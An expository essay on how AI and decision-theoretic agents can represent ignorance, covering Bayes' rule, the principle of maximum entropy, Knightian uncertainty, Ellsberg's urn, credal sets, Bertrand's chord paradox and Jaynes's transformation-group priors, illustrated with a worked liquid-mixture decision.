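# Representing ignorance in AI agents beyond the principle of maximum entropy

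## What it means for an agent to be ignorant

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Agents rarely know everything relevant to a choice, so a theory of rational choice needs a way to represent what they do not know. Most theories use a probability distribution, which assigns each possibility a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent believes in it, with the numbers adding up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes the theory built on such numbers as the dominant account of practical rationality.

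An agent that meets something new has little information for choosing a probability distribution. Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* traces the best-known general rule for such cases to a 1957 paper by the physicist Edwin T. Jaynes. By then, some economists had been arguing for decades that a single distribution cannot represent certain kinds of ignorance.

### Priors, evidence and choice

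The prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it sees the evidence in question. When evidence E arrives, the agent drops every possibility that E excludes and rescales the remainder so that the total is 1 again. The new probability of a hypothesis H is therefore

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The last form is Bayes' rule. It is useful because P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is often easy to work out. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent's prior for each is 1/2. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. If the coin then lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises to (1 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, and after ten heads in a row it is 1024/1025. A hypothesis with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, because the rule multiplies the prior.

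To choose an action, the agent also needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number measuring how good that outcome would be. An action's expected utility is the sum of probability times utility over all possibilities. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. A bet that pays 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails has an expected utility of 0.5 for an agent that thinks the coin is fair, so the agent should accept it.

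Both calculations depend on the prior. Jaynes (1968) pointed out in *Prior Probabilities* that once a statistician has specified how the data arise, how bad each error would be and what the data are, the choice between reasonable courses of action depends only on the prior. He also held that two people with the same information should assign the same prior. The statistician Leonard J. Savage and his school held that they could reasonably assign different ones.

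The oldest rule that would meet Jaynes's demand is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to favor any of them. Under this rule, someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls gives drawing a red ball a probability of 1/2.

### The principle of maximum entropy

The principle of indifference does not help an agent that knows a little. Jaynes illustrated this in 1962 lectures with a problem that van Enk (2014) reproduces in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average was 4.5 spots, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face for the next throw.

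Many distributions have a mean of 4.5. One puts half the probability on four and half on five. Another puts 0.3 on one and 0.7 on six. Jaynes chose among them by their entropy, a measure of spread that he took from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is 0 when one possibility has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n possibilities are equally probable. The principle of maximum entropy is the rule that, of all distributions that fit what is known, one should adopt the one with the greatest entropy. For the die, the solution has the form

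pₙ = e^(λn) / Z,

where Z makes the six numbers add up to 1 and λ is whatever value brings the mean to 4.5. The Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* works this out numerically and finds λ ≈ 0.371, so that each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. The probabilities from one to six are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. With natural logarithms their entropy is 1.61, against 0.69 for the even split between four and five. Had the average been 3.5, λ would have been 0 and every face would have had probability 1/6, as the principle of indifference requires.

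Jaynes's reason for the rule is that an agent should assume no more than it knows when it assigns probabilities. Splitting the probability evenly between four and five fits the reported average, but an agent that did this would be certain that the next throw is not a six, which the report does not support. Any distribution with less than the maximum entropy is in this sense more definite than the agent's information justifies.

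Jaynes added an argument from counting. If 100 throws of a die give 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes, they average 4.5, and their proportions are close to the maximum-entropy probabilities. Fifty fours and fifty fives also average 4.5, but the first set of results can occur in more than 10³⁶ times as many different orders. As the number of throws grows, the frequencies that can occur in the most orders approach the maximum-entropy distribution. Jaynes did not claim that experiments would always match the prediction. If the results keep departing from it, a constraint the agent did not know about must be at work, and he considered the principle most useful then. His example was the failure of classical statistical mechanics around 1900 to predict the heat capacities of real substances, which turned out to be an early sign that energy comes in discrete levels.

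### Known chances, unknown chances and unawareness

The die problem involves two kinds of probability. A chance is a property of the process, such as the long-run frequency with which this die, thrown in this way, lands on six. A degree of belief belongs to the agent, which may or may not know the chance. An agent that knows the chances is hardly ignorant of the die, even though it still cannot tell what the next throw will be.

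Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, made the difference between known and unknown chances central to economics. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances is available, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no such distribution is available, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can estimate the outcome, and even how good that estimate is, but has no set of comparable decisions from which to calculate a frequency. Uncertainty for which an agent has no grounds to assign a single probability is now called Knightian uncertainty, and economists also call it ambiguity.

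Knight is less clear about whether the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty should change how people act. In one chapter he wrote that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on how favourable the opinion is. In the next he held that the distinction makes no difference to conduct when only a single instance is at issue, because people turn their estimate into a fraction and treat it like any other probability. Someone who defends representing uncertainty with a single probability distribution can fully accept the second remark.

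The economist John Maynard Keynes took a more radical position in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. He understood probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion, and denied that this relation always has a numerical value. The passages in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* show that he also thought we sometimes cannot even say that one probability is greater than another. Knight's manufacturer lacks the data to compute a number, but on Keynes's account there may be no number to find, even with better data or harder thinking.

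Both men were mostly concerned with people who can at least list what might happen. Unawareness means that an agent has no representation of a possibility, as opposed to being unsure how probable it is. Formal models of belief begin with a set of possibilities that matter in the context, and the agent spreads its probability over that set. A possibility outside the set gets no probability at all, rather than a low one. The principle of maximum entropy cannot help, since it only divides probability among the listed possibilities. Knight touched on this when he added to his list of uncertainties, "for completeness", events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

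A related term from learning theory is realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. This assumption can be false because of unawareness or simplification. For example, an agent that considers only coins with a constant bias does not consider the true hypothesis about a coin whose bias changes as it wears down, even if the agent's designers know that coins wear.

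### The same number from different knowledge

An agent can assign the same probability to an outcome whether or not it knows the chances. The probability of heads is 1/2 for a coin that the agent knows to be fair, and the principle of indifference also gives 1/2 for a coin of unknown bias. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis use the example of an oddly shaped object with sides marked A and B. An agent that has never seen it thrown gives A a probability of 50%. A trustworthy friend then reports that the object landed on A in half of 500 games. The probability is still 50%, though the agent has learned a good deal about the object.

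The orthodox reply is that the two agents differ in their other beliefs. If an agent spreads its probability evenly over every possible bias of the coin, then after ten heads in ten tosses Bayes' rule gives 11/12 for another head, whereas an agent certain that the coin is fair stays at 1/2. Even before the first toss, the two agents would bet differently on more than one toss. Van Enk shows that the probability of getting a given outcome twice in a row is the square of its probability plus the variance of the agent's beliefs about the chance. Two heads therefore have probability 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for the coin of unknown bias, because a first head makes it more likely that the coin favours heads. After 500 tosses with 250 heads, the second agent's probability that the next two tosses are both heads has fallen to about 0.2505.

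A single distribution can represent how much the agent knows, provided that it ranges over chances as well as outcomes. The maximum-entropy solution to the die problem ranges only over outcomes, and van Enk, following earlier critics, finds that this matters. For a die with a reported average of 3.5, the principle gives every face a probability of 1/6, the same as if the agent had heard nothing. If the agent instead starts with an even distribution over all possible sets of chances and conditions on the average, it gets 0.193 each for three and four, and 0.141 each for one and six. The second calculation takes into account that knowing the average excludes almost every loaded die.

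The reply does not explain where the even distribution over biases came from. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, imagined a spectator at three tennis matches. The spectator knows that the players in the first match are equally good, has never heard of either player in the second, and knows that one player in the third is far better but has no idea which. Even odds seem right for all three. A distribution over one player's chance of winning would have a sharp peak at 1/2 for the first match and most of its weight near 0 and 1 for the third. For the second, choosing any particular shape seems to require an assumption that the spectator has no grounds for.

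### Ellsberg's urn

The value of a single bet on a single event depends on the event's probability, not on the variance, so an agent that maximizes expected utility must treat the fair coin and the unknown coin alike. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people treat known and unknown probabilities differently.

An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise.

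| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, each time choosing the bet whose chance of winning they know. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. For someone who maximizes expected utility, preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r, so no probabilities fit both preferences. A distribution over the possible contents of the urn does not remove the contradiction, since for a single draw it reduces to one value each for r, b and y. The principle of maximum entropy gives 1/3 to each colour, so an agent that follows it is indifferent within each pair.

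The choices break axioms from which Savage had derived the rule of maximizing expected utility with a single probability distribution. Ellsberg put his problems to leading theorists, and some, including Paul Samuelson, chose as the axioms require, but Savage did not. Among those who broke the axioms, a minority consistently preferred the bets with unknown chances.

It is unclear how much this proves about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the pattern robust in many experiments but cites later ones that found it less often. It also reports that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people carry over a habit of suspicion from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may well have rigged it. On that view, the suspicion is misplaced in the experiments, and an agent without it would have no reason to copy the subjects.

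Those who take the choices at face value usually stop using a single distribution to represent beliefs. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent an agent's beliefs; convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For the urn, it contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to 2/3. An option's lower and upper expectations are its smallest and largest expected values across the set, and the last column of the table gives them for each bet. Ranking by lower expectation puts bet I above bet II (1/3 against 0) and bet IV above bet III (2/3 against 1/3), which matches the common pattern of choices.

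### The mixture case

The marbles come in three colours, but in many problems the unknown quantity varies continuously. The mixture case is a simple decision of this kind, and it is enough to contrast the main ways of representing ignorance.

An agent controls a process that combines two liquids. Let x be the ratio of the first liquid to the second. The agent knows that x lies between 1/3 and 3 and has no other information about it. The process is safe if x is at most 2. Running it pays 1 if it is safe and −5 if it is not, and refusing to run it pays 0. If p is the agent's probability that the process is safe, the expected utility of running it is

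p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5.

This is greater than 0 only if p exceeds 5/6, or about 0.833.

If the agent had a long record of similar batches, it would face risk in Knight's sense. Running the process would have an expected value of 0.4 if 90% of those batches had a ratio of 2 or less, so the agent should go ahead, but if only 80% did, the expected value would be −0.2 and it should refuse. Without such a record, the agent faces Knightian uncertainty. If it represents its ignorance by the set of all distributions over the range from 1/3 to 3, the vacuous credal set for this problem, running the process has a lower expectation of −5 and an upper expectation of 1. If the tank also contains a residue that reacts with the first liquid at any ratio, and the agent has no concept of residues, its calculation omits that danger entirely.

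An agent that wants a single value of p might use the principle of maximum entropy, but the entropy formula above applies only to separate possibilities. Jaynes extended it to continuous quantities by comparing the distribution p(x) with a second function, m(x), which represents complete ignorance of x. When the agent knows only the range of x, the maximum-entropy distribution is m(x), rescaled to add up to 1. The principle does not supply m(x), and Jaynes acknowledged that the conclusions depend on it.

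## How a change of description changes the answer

The simplest choice for m(x) is a constant, which gives equal intervals of x equal probability. Most people would apply the principle of indifference to a continuous quantity this way. In the mixture case, the ratio would then be as likely to lie between 1 and 1.5 as between 2 and 2.5. But the agent could have described the same tank with a different number, and giving equal intervals of that number equal probability can lead to a different decision.

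### Wine and water

The mathematician Richard von Mises made this difficulty famous with the example of a mixture of wine and water. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, traces it to pairs of inversely related variables. The ratio of wine to water times the ratio of water to wine is always 1, so a distribution that is even over one ratio is uneven over the other.

The mixture case has the same structure. Suppose the agent uses x, the ratio of the first liquid to the second. The range from 1/3 to 3 has length 8/3, and the safe part, from 1/3 to 2, has length 5/3, so the process is safe with probability 5/8. Running it has an expected utility of 6 × 5/8 − 5 = −1.25, so the agent refuses.

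Now suppose the agent uses y = 1/x, the ratio of the second liquid to the first. This also lies between 1/3 and 3, and the process is safe if y is at least 1/2. The safe part has length 5/2, so the probability of safety is (5/2) / (8/3) = 15/16. The expected utility is now +0.625, so the agent runs the process, which it did not do when it used x, even though it has the same information.

Suppose an agent knows only that a mixture contains two liquids and that x, the ratio of the first to the second, is between 1/3 and 3. Let y = 1/x. An even distribution over y corresponds to a density of 3/(8x²) over x, which is 81 times as high at x = 1/3 as at x = 3. The probability that there is more of the first liquid than the second is therefore only 1/4 for an agent that uses an even distribution over y, compared with 3/4 for one that uses an even distribution over x. Both agents favor one liquid,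 although neither has any information about which is more plentiful.

An obvious repair is to use the first liquid's share of the total, which treats the two liquids alike. If x is a ratio of volumes, that share lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and the process is safe up to 2/3. The probability of safety is then 5/6, which equals the break-even value. But the agent could equally well use the share by weight. If the first liquid is twice as dense as the second, the probability of safety becomes 7/8, which is above break-even, so the agent runs the process.

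| Quantity with an even distribution | Range | Safe part | Probability of safety | Expected utility of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of first to second | 1/3 to 3 | up to 2 | 5/8 | −1.25 |
| Ratio of second to first | 1/3 to 3 | from 1/2 | 15/16 | +0.625 |
| Share of first by volume | 1/4 to 3/4 | up to 2/3 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Share of first by weight | 2/5 to 6/7 | up to 4/5 | 7/8 | +0.25 |

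### Dividing up the possibilities

The difficulty also arises when the agent has only a short list of possibilities. Keynes, who gave the principle of indifference its name, illustrated this with a book whose cover the agent has not seen. The cover is either red or not red, and an agent with no reason to favour either gives red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue also get 1/2 each, so three mutually exclusive possibilities have a total probability of 3/2.

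Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, mention a paradox in which the probability that a book is coloured depends on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "coloured" and "not coloured", the probability is 1/2. If they are seven colours, black and white, it is 7/9. The principle of maximum entropy gives the same two answers because it spreads probability evenly over whichever list is used. Shackel and Rowbottom note that two defenders of the principle, Paris and Vencovská, claim that applying it correctly removes this paradox.

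A common reply is that indifference should apply only to the most specific possibilities. This works for two tossed coins. One head can occur in two ways, so giving the four detailed outcomes equal probability yields the familiar 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for no heads, one head and two heads, rather than 1/3 each. Norton objects that these numbers are right because we know that someone tossed the coins fairly and independently. Two coins in a collector's display case are more likely to show one head and one tail, so that visitors can see both sides.

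Colours have no most specific division anyway, because they form a continuous spectrum and any band of it divides into narrower ones. Giving equal probability to equal bands of wavelength makes 400 to 500 nanometres as likely as 600 to 700. Those bands correspond to frequencies of 600 to 750 terahertz and 430 to 500 terahertz, so giving equal probability to equal bands of frequency makes the first more than twice as likely as the second. Physicists routinely use both quantities, and neither looks contrived.

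Norton also gives a finite example, a diamond-shaped board with rows of one, three, five, three and one squares. Someone has chosen a square in an unknown way. If the five rows are equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom have probability 1/5 each. Both lie in the middle column, so that column must have probability at least 2/5. But the columns are arranged just like the rows, so the middle column should have probability 1/5. An agent could avoid the contradiction by giving each of the 13 squares probability 1/13. This policy is consistent, but the agent can use it only where there is an agreed list of the most specific possibilities.

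### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1888. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a chord at random, a chord being a straight line that joins two points of the circle. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. (Bertrand asked about shorter chords, but later writers reversed the question.)

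If the circle has radius 1, the sides of the triangle have length √3. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than a side exactly when d is less than 1/2. Bertrand reached three answers:

- Endpoints: fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle, and give equal arcs equal probability of containing the other end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the arc opposite the fixed corner, so the probability is 1/3.
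- Distance: fix the direction of the chord, and give equal probability to equal intervals of d. Since d runs from 0 to 1 and has to be less than 1/2, the probability is 1/2.
- Midpoint: give equal areas inside the circle equal probability of containing the chord's midpoint. The midpoint has to fall in a concentric circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong, because the question was badly posed. He thought an instruction to choose at random was incomplete when there were infinitely many possibilities.

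Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, rejects the midpoint answer because it gives the set of all diameters a probability of 0, even though the diameters together cover the whole disc. This reason seems inadequate, because the diameters also have probability 0 in the other two calculations. In one, a chord is a diameter only if its free end falls on one exact point, and in the other, only if d is exactly 0. Even without the midpoint answer, 1/3 and 1/2 would remain.

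Norton thinks the problem with chords is no deeper than the problem with colours. Shackel thinks it is deeper, because a chord is not a number. An interval of numbers has a natural size, its length, so one can at least propose that equal lengths get equal probability. The set of chords has no natural size. To measure it, one has to match each chord with a point in some other space, such as a line or a disc, and use that space's measure. There are infinitely many ways to do this. For any number p between 0 and 1, one can match the longer chords with the points from 0 to p and the remaining chords with the points from p to 1, which gives a longer chord probability p.

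### Why maximum entropy does not escape

Maximum entropy might seem to help here, since it picks the most spread-out distribution from among many candidates. For a continuous quantity, the analogue of the entropy formula is

h(X) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

which mathematicians call differential entropy. Let y be another description of the same quantity. A short interval of x with length dx becomes an interval of y with length |dy/dx| dx, and it contains the same probability. The density of y is therefore p(x) / |dy/dx|. Taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's distribution gives

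h(Y) = h(X) + E[ln |dy/dx|],

where E stands for the average. If the change is only one of units, as from metres to centimetres, the last term is the same for every distribution and the winner stays the same. If y = 1/x, the term is −2E[ln x], which differs from one distribution to another.

In the mixture case, the uniform distribution over x has a differential entropy of ln(8/3), or about 0.98, when calculated in terms of x, while the uniform distribution over 1/x has only about 0.23. The two values swap when entropy is calculated in terms of 1/x. Maximizing differential entropy therefore gives a uniform distribution over whichever variable the agent started with.

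Differential entropy is an entropy relative to ordinary length, according to the entry *Differential entropy* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Claude Shannon remarked that for continuous variables the measurement is "relative to the coordinate system" (quoted in Ellerman 2020, *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*).

Jaynes did not regard h(X) as the correct formula. Starting with the entropy of a finite set of points and letting the points become ever denser, he obtained

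−∫ p(x) ln [p(x) / m(x)] dx,

where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points. When the description changes, p and m change by the same factor, so their ratio and the whole expression stay the same. Once m(x) is fixed, the answer no longer depends on the description. But if m(x) is constant, the even distribution over x wins, and if m(x) is proportional to 1/x², the even distribution over 1/x wins. Choosing m(x) is therefore the original problem again.

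Jaynes called this the ancient ambiguity that had always plagued Bayesian statistics. He rejected the view that complete ignorance is too vague to need a definition, and compared its place in the theory of inference to zero's place in arithmetic. He also pointed out that methods that avoid priors have the same problem, because unbiased estimates and shortest confidence intervals also depend on the choice of parameterization.

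### A proof about the chords

According to Shackel and Rowbottom, Jaynes's 1973 solution to Bertrand's problem relies on symmetry and calculates no entropies. It has nevertheless left the impression that maximum entropy solves the problem. Shackel and Rowbottom set out to test what happens when one uses entropy to choose among all the distributions one can borrow for the chords.

This works only if four conditions hold. First, a correct measure of entropy applies to chords. Second, each distribution has a single entropy. Third, we can identify at least one distribution with maximum entropy. Fourth, if several distributions tie for the maximum, they all give the same probability of a longer chord. Shackel and Rowbottom grant the first two conditions for the sake of argument, using differential entropy, and attack the other two.

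The main proof uses the fact that a continuous distribution can have infinite entropy. A uniform distribution over an interval of length L has entropy ln L, which grows without bound as L grows. Chords can be matched with the points of an infinite line, so infinitely many distributions over chords have infinite entropy and tie for the maximum. Suppose one of them gives longer chords a probability above 1/2. Swapping the longer chords with the others in the matching produces another distribution with infinite entropy, which gives longer chords a probability below 1/2. The two distributions disagree, so Bertrand's paradox returns. The tied distributions could agree only if they all gave longer chords a probability of exactly 1/2.

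That leads to a new contradiction. Divide the chords that are not longer than the side into those shorter than half the side and the rest. The exchange argument also applies to each of these groups, so each must have a probability of 1/2, which adds up to 1. But together they are the chords that are not longer than the side, which must have a probability of 1/2. Shackel and Rowbottom call this the revenge paradox, and it affects only the principle of maximum entropy.

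Shackel and Rowbottom argue against ruling out distributions with unlimited entropy. Under the principle, we reject distributions for having too little entropy, so it can hardly justify rejecting these. They add that ruling them out would still not settle the answer, because the endpoint and distance calculations both use even distributions, which would tie for the maximum but give different answers, 1/3 and 1/2.

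The proof depends on allowing every way of matching chords with points, including ways that make no geometrical sense. If the measure is fixed and has a finite total, entropy has an upper limit. In the mixture case, for example, the entropy of a distribution over the range, in terms of x, cannot exceed ln(8/3). Shackel and Rowbottom accept that physical information can narrow a problem enough to avoid their result. A defender of maximum entropy can therefore avoid it by restricting the matchings, but this amounts to choosing m(x) on grounds other than maximum entropy.

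Some defenders of maximum entropy accept that it can give more than one answer. Shackel and Rowbottom, who name the philosopher Jon Williamson as one of them, reply that people thought giving more than one answer refuted the principle of indifference, and that Jaynes wanted his approach to assign just one prior to each state of knowledge.

### One question or several

Bertrand complained that his question was badly posed, which Shackel says could mean two things. A question may define a problem that has no unique solution, as when two simultaneous equations turn out to be the same equation. Or it may fail to define a problem, as when someone asks how much Fred weighs without indicating which Fred. Bertrand's chord example refutes the principle of indifference only if his question is of the first kind. Defenders of the principle can therefore argue that he treated several questions as one,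 which Shackel calls the Distinction strategy. Or they can argue that he asked a single question and look for what in it determines a single answer, which Shackel calls the Well-posing strategy.

In 1994, the philosopher Louis Marinoff distinguished seven versions of Bertrand's question about a random chord according to how someone produces the chord, and the principle of indifference gives each version its own answer. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, makes a related point about wine and water: a probability means nothing apart from the set of possibilities it belongs to. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle provided that the question is unambiguous and one applies the principle at the level where the random selection actually occurs.

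This is good advice for someone who knows how the chord was chosen. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that following it means giving up the principle of indifference in the cases the principle was meant for. The principle was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one, and nobody would need it if the problem already specified which quantity is evenly distributed. Shackel agrees, and adds that not knowing how the chord was chosen is just more ignorance. The objection is even stronger for an agent that has to act. In the mixture case, the agent may learn that x and 1/x belong to different questions, but it still has to run the process or refuse.

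Jaynes's 1973 solution is the main example of the Well-posing strategy. He argued that the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position, since Bertrand specified neither, and he obtained 1/2. Shackel objects that the argument applies to straws thrown across a floor, where a single straw can cross many circles, and that Bertrand mentions no such process. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) also concludes that the result depends on how the chords are selected. Jaynes did not see how to extend his approach to the wine and water problem.

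An agent could also give the methods equal weight and average their answers. Shackel argues that this only repeats the problem, because there is no natural measure on the set of methods either. In the mixture case, averaging 5/8 and 15/16 gives about 0.78, so the agent refuses to run the process. Adding an even distribution over 1/x², which gives 63/64, raises the average to about 0.85, so the agent runs it. Shackel concludes that the Distinction strategy fails. He has no proof that the Well-posing strategy must also fail, but sees no reason to expect it to succeed.

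A stricter definition can free the principle of indifference from contradiction, but the principle then determines fewer probabilities. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, builds a formal logic in which the principle applies only if exchanging some of the symbols leaves all the background information unchanged. For the chords, this requires that rotating the circle make no difference, and Swanson proves that every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with that requirement. For an unknown number c between 0 and 1, the principle requires nothing, but defining a second number in terms of c can change this. If the agent also defines d as 1 − c, the principle makes c as likely to lie in the lowest third of its range as in the highest. With a different definition of d, the principle gives the lowest third a probability of 1/2.

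A satisfactory answer must therefore do more than avoid contradiction. In the mixture case, it would lead to the same decision whether the agent recorded x, 1/x or the share by weight, and it would rely only on what the agent knows before measuring anything. Norton blames the assumption that ignorance must take the form of probabilities. Without a single distribution, it is easy to avoid depending on the description. The vacuous credal set contains the same distributions however the agent describes the mixture, so the lower and upper expectations of running the process stay the same. But the agent still needs a further rule to decide from those two numbers whether to run it. A theory that keeps a single prior has to supply m(x) and a reason for it that someone who started with a different description would also accept.

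## Choosing one prior by symmetry or simplicity

A single prior suits an agent that has to act because it gives every option one expected utility, so the agent can always reach a decision. If a rule could derive the prior from the agent's information alone, nobody could get a preferred answer by picking a convenient variable. The main proposals for such a rule are to use the symmetries of the problem or to favour hypotheses with short descriptions.

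### Jaynes's solution for the chords

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) agreed with most of his contemporaries that intuition is an unreliable guide to which events are equally likely, so he wanted to apply indifference to whole problems rather than events. If a question leaves some circumstance open and still has a definite answer, changing that circumstance produces an equivalent problem that must have the same answer. For example, a poker player does not know the order of the cards before the shuffle, so the probability of a hand must stay the same under all 52! rearrangements of the deck. This makes all hands equally likely. Jaynes called a set of such changes a transformation group.

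To apply this to Bertrand's question, he imagined tossing a long straw onto a circle of radius R. Let r be the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint of the resulting chord, which is longer than the triangle's side if r is less than R/2. Bertrand did not specify the direction from which anyone views the circle, its size or its position. Each omission restricts the answer:

- Rotation: turning the observer must make no difference, so the distribution of midpoints depends only on r.
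- Scaling: let F(a) be the probability that r is less than aR. A straw crosses a smaller circle with the same centre exactly when its midpoint lies inside that circle. To someone who sees only the smaller circle, the problem looks the same as before, which requires F(ab) = F(a) × F(b). The solutions are F(a) = a^q for some positive number q, so the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^q.
- Translation: the probability that the midpoint lies in a small range of distances dr and directions dθ is now proportional to r^(q−1) dr dθ. If the circle moves a distance b, the same straw has its midpoint at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre. The two circles have the same distribution only if r^(q−1) is constant, which means that q = 1.

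The probability of a longer chord is therefore 1/2. Scaling excludes the answer 1/3, which does not have the form F(a) = a^q, and translation excludes 1/4, for which q = 2. Jaynes noted that the translation requirement is strict enough to suffice by itself.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tested the result by standing over a five-inch circle on the floor and tossing broom straws at it. They sorted 128 successful tosses into ten groups by chord length, and the counts fitted the predicted distribution more closely than a random sample from it usually would.

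It is not obvious why a derivation from ignorance should predict how straws fall, and Jaynes's explanation was the thrower's lack of control. If the straws did not follow his distribution, they would have to produce different distributions on circles in different places, and someone who cannot reliably hit a five-inch circle does not have enough control to do that. A precise machine could produce any distribution, so the prediction holds only when whatever drives the process lacks such control. Jaynes thought this condition was common. He pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had correctly predicted the viscosity of gases by treating certain molecular arrangements as equally possible, without any data on the positions and velocities of molecules. Anyone who rejects indifference altogether has to explain successes like this one.

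### Darts and falling sticks

The argument assumes that moving the circle leaves the straw where it is. Alon Drory's *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* describes other procedures for which the same three symmetries give different answers. Suppose someone throws a dart with a straw that pivots on it, then turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle then changes the chord but leaves the midpoint in place. Translation symmetry therefore requires the midpoint to be equally likely to fall in any two regions of equal area within the circle, so q = 2 and the probability of a longer chord is 1/4.

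Drory obtained 1/3 by standing a pointed stick on the circumference and letting it fall. The only permissible translations keep the point of release on the circumference. They change the angle of the fall by a constant amount, so every angle must be equally likely. He released a stick 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (0.339) were longer than the side of the triangle. Jaynes's answer predicts about 181 such chords.

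One advantage of Jaynes's procedure over these is that a person can toss a straw without knowing where the circle is. The dart thrower has to adjust the straw to the circle, and the stick has to start on the circumference. If the agent knows that the process ignores the circle, 1/2 is the right answer, but Shackel objects that Bertrand did not say that it does. Drory concludes that transformation groups are a good tool for calculating a distribution once the selection procedure is known, especially when it is unclear which quantity the principle of indifference should apply to. They are useful to an agent that knows something about the process and lacks data on its results, but they do not give a prior to an agent that knows nothing about either.

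### The log-uniform prior

The same method works for a positive quantity x when the agent does not know the unit of measurement. If changing the unit multiplies every value by a, the new problem is equivalent to the old one, so the function m(x) that represents ignorance must satisfy

m(x) dx = m(ax) d(ax), and therefore m(x) = a × m(ax).

Setting x = 1 gives m(a) = m(1)/a, so m(x) must be proportional to 1/x. Statisticians call this the log-uniform prior because it is uniform over the logarithm of x. For example, x is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4.

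In the mixture case, switching from volume to weight multiplies x by the relative density of the two liquids. An agent that does not know whether its ratio refers to volume or weight, or how dense the liquids are, therefore has a reason to use this prior. Restricting it to the range from 1/3 to 3 gives a probability of safety of

ln(2 ÷ 1/3) / ln(3 ÷ 1/3) = ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.815.

The expected utility of running the process is 6 × 0.815 − 5, or about −0.11, so the agent refuses. It gets the same result if it starts from 1/x, because the safe range then runs from 1/2 to 3 and the probability is again ln 6 / ln 9. Converting to weight multiplies all the limits by the same factor, which cancels. The prior also gives each liquid a probability of 1/2 of being the more plentiful, as an agent without information about the mixture would want. Neither of the even distributions over the ratios does this.

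The agent must still apply the rule to the ratio. If it instead gave the first liquid's share by volume a density inversely proportional to that share, the probability of safety would be ln(8/3) / ln 3, or 0.89, and it would run the process. There is a good reason not to apply the rule to shares: scaling is not a symmetry of shares, since no mixture can contain twice a share of 3/4. But this reason assumes that scaling is the symmetry that matters. Adding a fixed amount of the first liquid to a tank raises x by a constant. If an agent also requires this to make no difference, m(x) must be constant, and no prior can be both constant and proportional to 1/x. Jaynes suspected that the wine and water problem was "overdetermined" in this way, with so much unspecified that no distribution satisfies every symmetry.

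The prior 1/x also cannot add up to 1 when x can be any positive number, because its total is then infinite. Statisticians call such priors improper and often use them anyway, because the distribution after an observation usually has a finite total. In the early 1970s, Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek found that two apparently valid Bayesian calculations can disagree when they start from an improper prior. Defenders reply that an improper prior is safe only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones. The mixture case avoids the problem because the range of x is known.

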